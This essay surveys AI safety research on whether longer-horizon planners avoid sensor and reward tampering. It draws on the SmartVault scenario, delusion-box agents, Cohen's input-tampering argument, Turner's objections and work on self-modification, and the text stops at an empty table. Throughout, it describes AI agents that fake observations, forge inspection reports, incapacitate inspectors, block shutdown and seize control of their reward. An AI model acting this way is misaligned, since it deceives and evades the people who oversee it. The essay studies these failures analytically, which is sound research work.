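# Would a planner that looks further ahead avoid actions that only look good to its sensors?

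## The question and the argument from foresight

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that predicts the results of possible action sequences and picks the one it scores highest. Chess programs are planners, and so are some robots and some reinforcement-learning systems, which learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The part of a planner that makes the predictions is its world model. A chess program's world model can be perfect, because the rules determine what each move does and the program has the whole board as input. A planner that acts in a warehouse or on a computer network has only observations, meaning the data from its sensors, and these can differ from the state of the world.

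When a planner's score depends on observations, making the sensors report a good state may be easier than bringing that state about, and a search that covers enough plans may find the easier way. Sensor tampering means making the sensors report a good state that does not exist.

Greater capability could make a planner more or less likely to tamper with its sensors. A stronger search considers more plans, including elaborate deceptions that no human would notice. But according to the argument from foresight, a stronger planner may also look further ahead, predict that the false observation will undermine one of its goals, and leave the sensors alone. If this argument were sound, the problem would shrink as AI systems improved, without special effort from their designers. However, it relies on several assumptions about what looking further ahead involves, and any one of them could be false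 even if the others are true.

Sensor tampering is distinct from two related terms, reward hacking and wireheading. Reward hacking, the broader term, means getting a high score in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. A coding model that rewrites the tests that grade its program hacks its reward by tampering, while a game-playing program that exploits a scoring glitch hacks its reward without touching a sensor. Wireheading is narrower. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* uses the word for cases where an agent intervenes in the provision of its own reward. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) traces the name to a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected to eat in order to activate a wire to the pleasure centres of their brains. A planner without a reward signal cannot wirehead in quite the way the rats did, but it can still tamper with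 its sensors.

### The vault and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an imaginary building, the SmartVault, designed to protect a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators, which can work together in complicated ways to stop even sophisticated robbers. The owners do not know how to operate the actuators, so they build an AI to do it.

The AI has three parts. A learned predictor takes the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge the predicted videos. They cannot follow most of the action sequences, but they can tell whether a video shows a diamond on its pedestal. A second model learns to predict these judgments, and a search procedure looks for an action sequence whose predicted video this model rates well. For simplicity, the vault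 commits to all its actions at once and observes the results afterwards. A more realistic vault would replan along the way, which Christiano and colleagues think would complicate the algorithm without affecting their discussion.

Suppose the search compares two plans for a night when a thief may come. One locks the doors and drops a cage, and the other hangs a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera lens. The predictor correctly predicts that, with the photograph up, the camera will show a diamond in every later frame, whoever walks through the door. If the thief has even a small chance of beating the locks and cage, the honest plan has a lower expected score than the photograph, so the search, working as designed, returns the photograph.

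Very many states of the world produce the same picture, and the score depends only on the picture. The Alignment Research Center, which published the scenario, compares this problem to the Fermat test, a quick check for prime numbers, in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* Every prime passes the test, but so do certain rare composite numbers called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Someone who draws numbers at random and keeps those that pass will mostly have primes, but someone who searches for passing numbers by the easiest route has no such assurance. A camera that is reliable under ordinary conditions can likewise become unreliable when a planner selects actions for their effect on it.

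More sensors would make tampering harder. The builders could add cameras that watch one another, or send a person to look. Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with this, because it may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans and because needing ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it is unstable. They treat a human inspector as one more sensor, and in the worst case they consider, the vault incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

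The argument from foresight relies on information about the deception that is already inside the planner. To predict correctly that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow represent that the camera no longer depends on what is in the room. The paper's own aim is to train the predictor to report this information, but the training might instead teach it to report what a human viewer would believe. The hope behind the argument is that the planner will use the information without such training, because the deception has consequences that count in its score.

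### What goes into the score

A planner of this kind gives each action sequence *a* a value by adding up scores over time:

V(a) = Σ w(t) · E[ u(x(t)) | a ], summed over t = 1, 2, …, T

Here x(t) is whatever the planner scores at step t, u is the scoring rule, E is the average over the possible outcomes that the world model predicts given *a*, and w(t) is the weight of step t. In the SmartVault, x(t) is the predicted camera picture. If x(t) is instead the predicted location of the diamond, the formula stays the same, but the photograph no longer raises the score.

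The counted span consists of the future steps whose outcomes enter the planner's score, which are those where w(t) is above zero. Hibbard gives two forms of w(t). The first is 1 up to some fixed horizon and 0 afterwards. The second is γ to the power t, with γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks gradually without ever reaching zero. Under the second form, an outcome fifty steps away has about half a per cent of the weight of an immediate one if γ is 0.9, and about 60 per cent if γ is 0.99.

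Planning depth, by contrast, is the number of steps ahead that the planner simulates, which can be more or fewer than the number whose outcomes it counts. These two quantities, the accuracy of the world model, and the content of the goal are four separate ways in which a planner may differ from one that people call less capable or less well designed. The vault can illustrate each of them. Suppose the photograph goes up on day 1 and an inspector will open the vault on day 30.

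- Planning depth: a planner that simulates ten days never reaches the visit.
- Counted span: a planner that simulates sixty days but adds up only the first ten predicts the visit, and the visit changes nothing in its total.
- Accuracy: a planner that simulates and counts all sixty days may have a world model that wrongly predicts that the inspector will stay at home.
- Content of the goal: a planner that gets the visit right, but scores only what the camera shows, gives the photograph full marks for as long as the photograph stays up.

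More computing power may increase depth, and more training data may improve accuracy, but neither changes u. The fourth planner has an observation-based goal, meaning one that is fully met when the observations or reward signals are right, whatever the world is like. A world-based goal is about the state of the world, as the planner's world model represents it.

Planning depth is less clear-cut in real systems. Christiano and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a brute-force search, but mention that a more interesting system might train a value function, which estimates the score still to come from a given situation. This lets a planner account for distant outcomes without simulating the days in between. But errors in the value function also affect how the planner rates its plans, so a planner that uses the function to account for day 30 depends less on search depth and more on the function's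 accuracy.

### The argument in five premises

With these distinctions in place the argument from foresight takes this form:

1. The planner has a later goal, something whose fulfilment depends on what happens after the sensors have begun to report falsely.
2. The false observation harms that goal.
3. The harm falls within the planning depth and within the counted span.
4. The world model predicts the harm.
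5. The planner scores the plan by that goal.

So the planner refrains from tampering.

Planning further ahead affects whether the third premise holds, and better prediction affects whether the fourth does. The first, second and fifth premises concern the planner's goals and how the deception affects it. A planner can look a thousand steps ahead without any of these three being true.

Even if all five premises hold, they show only that the deceptive plan's total includes a loss, not that the loss exceeds what the deception gains. If the photograph secures a month of perfect scores that the honest plan would probably have missed, and leads to two days of bad scores at the end, the deceptive plan still has the higher total. The planner avoids the deception only when some honest plan has a higher total.

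The search also compares the honest plan with several ways of tampering: the photograph alone, the photograph plus a jammed door that keeps the inspector out, and the photograph plus a forged inspection report. The second premise therefore has to hold for every deception good enough to compete with the honest plan, including those meant to escape the harm. A planner that predicts the inspector's visit can either give up the photograph or add a way to thwart the inspection, and the five premises do not determine which scores higher.

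### Two versions

People who find the argument plausible may have either of two stories in mind. In one, an inspector finds an empty pedestal, the alarm goes off, and from then on the planner receives the bad observations it had tried to avoid. In the other, the planner's goal is about the diamond itself, so a plan that ends with a photograph and no diamond scores badly even if nobody ever finds out. The two stories share the form of the argument but rely mainly on different premises.

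| Premise | Later observations expose the trick | The goal is about the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Later goal | Good pictures and reports later on | The diamond's being in the vault later on |
| 2. Harm | The trick must show up in something the planner scores | The tampering must cost the diamond, or serve it less well than an honest plan |
| 3. Reach | Depth and counted span must extend to the exposure | Depth and counted span must extend to the loss, which may come the same night |
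| 4. Prediction | The world model must predict the exposure | The world model must predict the theft behind a picture that shows none |
| 5. Scoring | Holds without further work, since the planner scores observations anyway | Someone must build or train the goal into the planner |

Looking further ahead matters mostly in the first version. There, a planner with an observation-based goal leaves the camera alone only if it foresees exposure, which usually takes time. In the second version, looking further ahead may make no difference. If the thief comes on the night the photograph goes up, a planner with the right goal rejects the plan after simulating a single night, while a planner with the wrong goal accepts it however far ahead it looks.

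### When the trick comes out

A commenter made an argument close to the first version in the discussion beneath Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the SmartVault scenario. The participants were comparing an honest vault with one in which a box feeds the camera a simulation of what a human would expect to see. The commenter argued that an AI in the second vault has blinded itself. Real threats, which the simulation leaves out, could disrupt the tampering and reveal the missing diamond, so the AI's predictions should be wrong more often than in the honest vault. This argument concerns prediction error and doesn't go on to conclude that a planner would refrain from tampering. But it supports the second premise, because a planner that has cut itself off from the room cannot easily protect its deception from what happens there.

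The same commenter had a simpler reason for optimism. If both vaults yield the same observations, they get the same score, so the planner has no reason to take the narrow and complicated path to the tampered one. The reply was that the scores are equal only once the planner has reached one of the vaults, and the untampered one may be much harder to reach. Tampering with a camera takes roughly the same effort whatever the camera is supposed to show, whereas real success gets harder as the task becomes more ambitious. The commenter accepted this for most tasks and attributed the disagreement to the diamond already being on its pedestal at the start, which means that success only requires keeping things as they are. The reply was that this also gets harder as the thieves get better.

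Whether a planner fakes success depends on how the gain from deception compares with the loss from exposure. The gain is the gap between the fake success and the best real success available, so it grows as the task gets harder. The loss depends on other things, such as who inspects the vault and when. A planner that refrains from faking an easy job may therefore fake a hard one under the same inspections.

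The commenter then put the case for exposure more carefully. An accurate world model would assign some probability to somebody removing the box while the AI is blind to the room, and so to a sudden break in the observations. The commenter added that the difference disappears if a successor AI guards and maintains the box, so that its removal has a negligible probability. The other side agreed that tampering which never leaves a signal seems rather unrealistic, but kept it as a clean test case and expected that more realistic counterexamples exist too. On this account, the planner can influence the probability of exposure. If a plan has a 10 per cent chance of exposure and would lose 100 points if exposed, the risk lowers its value by 10 points, and posting a guard that cuts the chance to 1 per cent restores 9 of them.

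### When the diamond itself counts

The second version is easier to attribute. In a short 2013 note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard explains why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. He writes that his motives refer to his model of the world. From that model he predicts that the drug would change his future motives, so that he would stop valuing his health and the people close to him, and this would be bad for things he cares about now. His explanation contains all five premises: he has later goals (health and human relations), addiction harms them, the harm lies within the future he considers, his model predicts it, and he judges the plan by what he values now.

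In the last step, which can be called present-goal evaluation, the planner scores every predicted future by the goal it has now, not by the goal or reward signal it would have then. Without this step, the argument would support the opposite conclusion. An addict may rate the drugged life highly, so a planner that adopted the ratings it would have as an addict would take the drug.

Hibbard adds that the approach requires an accurate model of the environment, which is the fourth premise. He does not regard this as a special weakness, because planners with bad models will fail in simpler and more serious ways. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. This answer is fair for gross errors, but less reassuring for a model that is good at most things and poor at predicting the remote effects of tampering. A planner with such a model could work well for a long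 time before that weakness mattered.

Hibbard's earlier paper gives a formal counterpart in a small example. The environment consists of three on/off variables that follow a fixed rule, except that at each step one of them has a 1 per cent chance of taking the opposite value. The agent's two sensors show two of the variables, and at each step it scores 1 if it correctly guesses the third and 0 if not. It can also tamper with its sensors by turning on a switch that replaces both readings with values it chooses. The agent first learns the rule by observation. Hibbard then proves that it will leave the switch off, because its model predicts that turning it on would stop it from observing the two visible variables, make its later guesses about the third less accurate and lower its score.

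The size and timing of the loss follow from the rule. The third variable always repeats what one of the visible ones showed a step earlier, so throwing the switch doesn't make the agent's guesses any less accurate at that step. If the switch stays on, the agent guesses right 99 per cent of the time at the next step, about 96 per cent after seven steps, 72 per cent after seventy, and 51 per cent after 350, which is close to chance. A planner that scored only the current step would have no reason to prefer the switch off. The argument therefore needs its third premise here, although looking one step further is enough to give the planner that reason.

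The agent in this example keeps its sensors accurate only as long as it needs them to serve its goal. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic environment (where the 1 per cent becomes zero), an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so its score no longer favours continued observation. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) repeats this exception but still recommends the method for AI systems "in our universe", where chance events keep observation valuable. Even when an agent no longer needs its sensors and has no reason to preserve them, a goal about the hidden variable gives it no reason to falsify them. The SmartVault's planner does have a reason to falsify its sensors, because the photograph raises its score.

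Hibbard also says explicitly that he shows by examples that such agents can exist, and does not prove that some broad class of agents leaves its sensors alone. The designer wrote a goal about the hidden variable into the example agent, and the proof assumes that goal.

Evaluating plans by an agent's present goal does not by itself stop the agent from fooling its sensors. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* describes an agent in a small world of rocks and diamonds, where the agent's own actions can change the description of what earns reward. An agent that judges plans by the current description pursues the diamonds and does not rewrite the description. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that the SmartVault's algorithm is of this same type. It scores every predicted future by its current rule, so it gains nothing from altering that rule. But it still hangs up the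 photograph, because its current rule is about what the camera shows.

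## Planners scored on what their sensors report

The argument from foresight works only if a false observation would harm one of the planner's later goals. A planner scored on its observations has later goals in a sense, because tomorrow's observations count toward its score just as today's do. But if the tampering lasts until tomorrow, it makes tomorrow's observations score well too, so simulating another day gives the planner no reason to avoid tampering.

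### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines this case with idealised planners modelled on AIXI, a theoretical agent that treats every computer program consistent with its observations so far as a possible description of its environment. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it exactly, but it is useful as a limiting case because it predicts as well as its data allow and simulates every future within the period over which it counts reward. If such an agent tampers with its sensors, poor prediction and shallow search are not the cause.

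The delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of its environment and applies a function to each observation before the agent receives it. The agent chooses the function, since each of its actions has two parts: a program for the box and an ordinary action that affects the world. The rest of the environment has no access to the program. At first the box passes every observation through unchanged, and the agent has to learn from experience that part of its action alters its own input. The photograph in the SmartVault is a delusion box that can show only one picture.

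Ring and Orseau consider four agents with access to the box. All four learn about their environment in the same way and differ only in what they score and which steps count.

| Agent | What it scores | Which steps count | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward, a number from 0 to 1 that arrives with each observation | The next m steps, equally | Yes, to set the reward to 1 |
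| Goal-seeking | One point, once, when its observations pass a fixed test | All steps, each worth half as much as the one before | Yes, when this is quicker than doing the task |
| Prediction-seeking | One point for each observation it predicts correctly | The next m steps, equally | Yes, to produce a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | How improbable its whole history of observations was | Only the step m steps ahead | Not consistently |

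### The threshold for the reinforcement-learning agent

Let P be the probability that the agent gives to the box existing, and r its average reward per step when it doesn't use the box. Suppose it programs the box to report a reward of 1. It then receives 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if not, so this plan is worth at least P per step. If it leaves the box alone, it receives r per step if the box exists and at most 1 if not, which is worth at most P·r + (1 − P). The box is certain to win when

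P > P·r + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r).

The threshold is about 0.67 when r is 0.5, 0.83 when r is 0.8, and 0.99 when r is 0.99.

The derivation favours honesty by assuming that an honest agent earns perfect rewards if there is no box, and that an agent which tries to program a non-existent box earns nothing. This is why Ring and Orseau write that the agent switches "no later than" the threshold. If honest work earns 0.8 whether or not the box exists, the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.8. If trying to program a non-existent box also loses the agent no reward, any P above zero is enough for it to switch.

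The result does not depend on how many steps are counted. Counting m steps multiplies both totals by m, so m cancels, and weights that shrink over time cancel in the same way. If P = 0.9 and r = 0.8, the box scores at least 9 points over ten steps and honesty scores at most 8.2. Over a thousand steps, those bounds become 900 and 820, so the planner still chooses the box, and the gap is a hundred times wider.

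A better world model doesn't help either. As Hibbard points out, an agent that explores an environment containing the box can bring P as close to 1 as it likes, and the threshold is below 1 whenever honest work earns less than perfect rewards. An agent that learns enough about the environment will therefore choose the box.

### The other three agents

For the goal-seeking agent, the threshold depends on how much time the box saves. Suppose the honest route takes ten steps, but a string of three observations would pass the test. Since each step halves the value of success, the box is worth at least P/8 and the honest route at most 1/1,024. The agent therefore prefers the box once P exceeds 1/128, which is less than 1 per cent. Each extra step on the honest route halves this threshold, so the agent will try the box on weaker evidence that it exists when the task is harder.

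The prediction-seeking agent, like the agent in Hibbard's example, scores points for correct guesses. But it guesses its own next observation instead of a hidden variable, so tampering with its observations makes the task easier. Once it considers the box more likely than not to exist, it programs the box to show it a predictable sequence in place of observations from the real environment, which it might guess wrong.

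The knowledge-seeking agent scores well when an observation rules out environments that it had considered possible. Observations from a program that the agent wrote itself can rule out few of them, so the box limits how much it can learn. The second premise of the argument from foresight therefore holds for this agent, even though it scores only its history of actions and observations, because the deception lowers that score.

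Ring and Orseau formally state this exception only for a version of the agent that already knows its true environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. The result also depends on what the box can do. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the agent may prefer real observations if the box cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability and the agent cannot predict its environment. A box with a source of randomness would be more attractive to the agent, because each toss of a fair coin halves the probability of the whole history. An agent that scores improbability therefore gains from every toss, although it learns nothing about the world from them.

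*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the same fault in a related agent, which is distracted by noise when it should be working out what kind of environment it is in. A later design instead scores information gain, which is how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about its environment. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a set of browser demonstrations in small grid worlds, an agent with a scoring rule like the 2011 knowledge-seeker's becomes fixated on noise, while one that scores information gain does not. Neither agent would be much use for guarding a diamond. Hibbard objects that knowledge-seeking agents have very specialised goals, whereas designers need a method that works for many tasks.

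Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, and Hibbard agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs. The lack of complete proofs matters most for the knowledge-seeking agent. The reinforcement-learning result follows by simple arithmetic if one accepts the set-up, but the set-up is its weak point, because it assumes that the agent loses nothing by using the box and that nothing reacts when it does.

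### Agents that can die

Ring and Orseau then place each agent's program inside the environment, which can now read and rewrite it. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which scores 1 at every step where its original program is intact and 0 otherwise.

Ring and Orseau work through a case in which the environment can replace the reinforcement-learning agent only with a "simpleton" that always acts the same way and receives no reward. As long as the original agent survives, it can use the box to set its reward to 1. It therefore scores the same as the survival agent at each step, and the best possible versions of the two behave identically. Ring and Orseau expect real agents of this type to do the same under reasonable circumstances.

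This agent does foresee a later harm, but the harm comes from whatever might rewrite its program, so its best response is to protect the program and leave the box running. The box also does not impair the agent the way the drug in Hibbard's note would have impaired him, because the agent can overwrite just the reward and still receive all other information about the world, including signs of danger.

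The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents cannot do this, because they have to replace the observations themselves, and a blinded agent may miss a threat. Ring and Orseau see two likely outcomes for the goal-seeker. It may first reach safety by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box, or it may pursue its goal honestly, unless the honest route is dangerous. The prediction-seeker has to gather information to live longer, but doing so causes prediction errors, so it may still find the box appealing. Foresight can therefore favour honesty for these two agents, depending on the dangers around them. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its program, but it does not turn into a survival agent, because staying intact does not by itself bring new knowledge.

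### An agent that has to work out what its reward tracks

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent is defined to maximise the reward number. A learning system might instead conclude from experience that reward comes from doing its task well, and so would have no use for a delusion box. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would test this conclusion and find it false.

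They imagine a magic box whose display always shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, and a program reads the number from the image and sends it to the agent as its reward. The designers have specified their goal perfectly, so only the physical connection between the display and the agent can go wrong. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two hypotheses the agent could form. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the display, and the proximal hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera films. Both fit everything that has happened so far, because the two numbers have always matched.

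The agent can test which hypothesis is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the display and the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, which rules out the distal hypothesis. From then on, the agent chooses actions for their effect on what the camera sees.

Testing loses the agent some reward, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many steps the agent counts. Suppose the agent earns 0.8 per step, gives the proximal hypothesis a 10 per cent chance, and would lose one step's reward by testing. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent can raise its reward to 1 afterwards, a gain of 0.2 per step, so the expected gain is 0.02 for each later step. An agent that counts five steps would lose 0.8 for an expected gain of 0.08, so it leaves the camera alone, while one that counts a thousand expects to gain about 20. With these numbers, testing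 is worthwhile once more than forty later steps count. Looking further ahead therefore makes this agent more likely to tamper, whereas it made no difference to the choice in Ring and Orseau's calculation. Cohen likewise says that the conclusion depends on fairly long time horizons.

The full argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
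2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing the cost of a test against the value of the information.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap.
5. With a rich enough set of actions, gaining lasting control over the reward is probably possible.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents in a contest that it is possible to win.

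The first four assumptions imply that the agent would run the test and switch to pursuing the camera's number, and the last two imply that this would endanger people. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would never finish securing the camera, because more energy can always reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. They argue that it would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

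The interviewers asked why the agent would not just overwrite the memory cell that holds its reward. Cohen answered that the agent would expect people to notice and shut it down the next day, so the plan scores well only if the agent also stops them. He doubts that the argument applies to moderately advanced agents, because they could not win a struggle with people and would be switched off for anything that looked bad. Foresight seems to deter such agents from tampering, since they would expect to be caught, but only as long as they expect to lose. If Cohen is right on both points, greater capability could first make tampering rarer and later bring it back in a more dangerous form.

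### Objections to the assumptions

Cohen gives cases where the assumptions fail. A chess program would probably violate the third, since "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell. A system that works in the physical world has to model cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity. Cohen also designed a pessimistic agent that violates the second assumption by judging each plan by the worst of the agent's plausible world models. An agent that counts only the next few rewards violates the fourth. The fifth might fail if designers sealed an agent in a room with its operator and had it count only the rewards it receives before the door opens.

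One of the interviewers suggested holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal hypothesis, under which reward equals the camera's number except when someone sends the "doesn't count" signal. Enough such exceptions might make the hypothesis so complicated that the agent ignores it. Cohen would like researchers to find out whether this could work.

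Alex Turner disputes the underlying picture of training in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner imagines an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which are about rubbish and bins. The AI may later learn what the button does, but its training has not strengthened any computation aimed at the button. Turner adds that an intelligent AI with a goal about rubbish would avoid pressing the button, because it would expect this to change its goal and leave rubbish uncollected. This is the second version of the argument from foresight, with a goal about the world that came from training.

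Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly from its rewards without using a world model. Turner also accepts that AIXI would tamper with its reward, since it is defined to maximise reward. The objection is about whether trained systems resemble Ring and Orseau's agents, so it does not refute their result. A contributor to a later forum discussion, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, argues that Turner's claim fails even within its limits because of meta-learning, in which training produces a system that itself learns while it runs.

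Cohen's reply to this kind of objection uses an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty times each. To do well, the agent has to spend the early rounds learning what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. It can then tamper with that observation. The example shows that a versatile agent has to use the score, but not that its goal is a high score. Someone who plays a new game to entertain a child also watches the score to learn the rules, and would gain nothing by altering it.

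The two sides also disagree about what evolution implies for AI training. Turner points out that evolution selected people for spreading their genes without making this their goal, so selecting AI systems for high reward need not produce systems that pursue reward. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and selects only on what happens in real lives, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training algorithm with a world model, Cohen argues, can test behaviour in situations that have not yet occurred.

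Part of the dispute is about wording. Where others say that an agent just wants to win at chess, Cohen says that it believes reward comes from winning at chess, and he regards these as the same claim. In his terms, Turner's rubbish collector is an agent for which the third assumption fails. It is still disputed whether training would leave capable, general systems with so strong a bias, and the magic-box example cannot settle that.

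### Later work on long-term planning

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) extend the argument from reinforcement learning to long-term planning agents in general. They propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, because tests are unlikely to reveal their dangerous tendencies. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, explains that testers may have to give an AI an opportunity to escape human control to find out whether it would try. The proposal treats long-term planning as a source of danger, contrary to the argument that foresight is a protection.

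A common way to restrain reinforcement-learning systems is to penalise behaviour to which a trusted model assigns low probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show mathematically that this becomes unreliable for advanced agents when the trusted model is a Bayesian predictor, which learns by weighing many hypotheses about how a trusted person acts. Their experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the result matters in practice, though they thought the systems of the time were too weak to show the exact failure.

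Another idea is to protect the source of the reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers a sealed module inside the agent that works out what people would want to reward and punishes attempts to modify the module. An agent that aims for a high output from the module still has a motive to hack it, and an advanced agent keeps trying to get past each new defence. An "observation-utility agent" lacks this motive because it applies its own scoring rule to the observations it predicts, so it gains nothing by seizing a module. The SmartVault's planner is an agent of this kind, but it still hangs up the photograph. Hibbard's remedy is to apply the scoring rule to the world model rather than to observations.

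## Planners that judge the future by their present goal

An agent with a delusion box keeps its goal and changes its observations. A planner that can edit its own program can get a perfect score more directly, by replacing its goal with one that every situation satisfies. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent system would not do this, because it is more likely to achieve its current goal if its future versions still pursue that goal. A system that looks ahead will therefore protect its goal from changes, whether by itself or by others.

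Hibbard's refusal to take methamphetamine follows the same reasoning, and foresight does offer some protection in both cases. But Omohundro's paper contains no mathematics, and later attempts to formalise his argument showed that it also depends on present-goal evaluation, the fifth premise of the argument from foresight.

### Two conditions for leaving a goal alone

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose every action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the agent's next utility function, the rule that scores each situation from 0 to 1. In a second version of the model, the agent instead selects its next policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The agent can make any such change at any time. This exaggerates what a real machine could do, but if an agent with unlimited access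 to its own program would not misuse it, neither would an agent with less access.

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward after each one. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it values its plans, and the paper compares three ways of valuing them.

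To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose serious play earns 0.6 points per step and an agent that no longer cares about winning earns 0.1. The current step has a weight of 1, and each later step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, so the weights add up to 10.

| Agent | Which goal scores a future step? | Whose later choices does the agent predict? | Value of playing on | Value of replacing the goal |
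|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present policy's | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy's | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Those of the policy it will have then | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its goal, since a score of 1 at every step is the highest total possible. Counting more of the future strengthens this preference. If each step has 0.99 times the weight of the one before, the total is 100 if the agent replaces its goal and 60 if it keeps it. Everitt and colleagues note that the result also holds for a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts how the new goal would change its later choices. Such an agent foresees that it will stop trying to win, but this does not lower the total it expects, because by then it will no longer score games by who wins.

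The ignorant agent judges by its present goal but expects to keep choosing moves as it does now, even after the change. It therefore rates the two plans equally and may disable itself by accident. A Mars rover of this type might drive into a rock and damage its computer, because it does not predict that the damage would affect its later decisions. Designers can easily build such an agent without meaning to, by treating it as separate from the world it acts on.

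The realistic agent judges the future by its present goal and correctly predicts its own later choices. Replacing the goal leaves the current move as good as before, worth 0.6, but every later step earns only 0.1. The remaining weights add up to 9, so the total is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, and the agent plays on. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of changing itself and judges those effects by its current utility function. Foresight meets the first condition but doesn't affect the second.

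The number of steps the agent counts also matters here, because the whole loss from replacing the goal comes after the current step. A realistic agent that counted only the current step would value both plans at 0.6 and have no reason to prefer either.

The theorem allows the realistic agent to change itself, but only into versions whose actions are as good as the original's by the original goal. The proof shows, step by step, that switching to a policy that acted worse after some possible observation would have a lower expected value than keeping the old policy, so an agent that chooses optimally would not switch. It could still make its program faster without changing its decisions. Designers therefore do not have to penalise self-modification, which would be hard to do without also discouraging useful improvements.

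Hibbard had earlier proved a weaker result: an agent will keep its utility function if it modifies itself only when doing so is strictly better. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is also true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent that doesn't modify itself when the options look equally good will leave its program alone, but it has no reason to protect that program.

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original goal, since they maximise it by definition. The theorem assumes that the agent already knows what each change to itself would do, which a real system would have to learn. It also covers only changes to the agent, and Everitt and colleagues add in a footnote that the chess agent may still tamper with the chess program to get high rewards without winning. If the agent's present goal is to receive reward, a rigged chess program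 satisfies that goal completely, and the realistic agent values this plan at 10.

### The reward box

The sealed reward module described earlier also illustrates the difference between protecting a goal and protecting its inputs. In *Robust Delegation*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call the module a box. They suggest running each plan's predicted outcome through the box as it is now, instead of predicting what the box will output later.

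A hypothetical warehouse robot has a box that counts delivery receipts and gives one point for each. When planning its day, the robot compares delivering 20 parcels with opening the box and fixing its output at 1,000.

- A robot that predicts the box's output values the honest plan at 20 and the break-in at 1,000.
- A robot that feeds the predicted receipts into today's box values the honest plan at 20 and the break-in at 0, because the break-in produces no receipts.

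Both robots predict the same events equally far ahead. The second is an observation-utility agent, a design that Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011. Demski says that attempts to keep a reinforcement-learning agent away from its reward repeatedly fail, but that switching to this design eliminates the problem.

But the robot may have a third plan, to print 1,000 false receipts. Today's box would count them all, so the second robot values the forgery at 1,000 and carries it out. Present-goal evaluation protects the box from the robot but doesn't make the receipts more reliable.

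Dewey's agents can start without a finished goal. They can instead have a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that depends on the agent's experience, and score a plan by the weighted average. The designers specify in advance how experience changes the probabilities, so the agent can learn without a reward signal that it could seize. But it still has to learn from something, usually people, and people can be influenced. Demski and Garrabrant describe a drug that makes people want only the drug. An agent that aims to satisfy human preferences might hand it out, because those preferences would then be much easier to satisfy.

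### Three targets for tampering

The rigged chess program, the broken box and the drug need different remedies. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) analyses which designs give an agent an incentive to interfere with each part of the process that produces its reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists the possible targets as the reward function's code, the users who train that function, and its inputs. Everitt and colleagues group the first two as reward-function tampering, because both change the rule that determines the agent's reward. Tampering with the inputs feeds false information into an unchanged rule.

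| Target | Example in the SmartVault | Does present-goal evaluation remove the incentive? | Other remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
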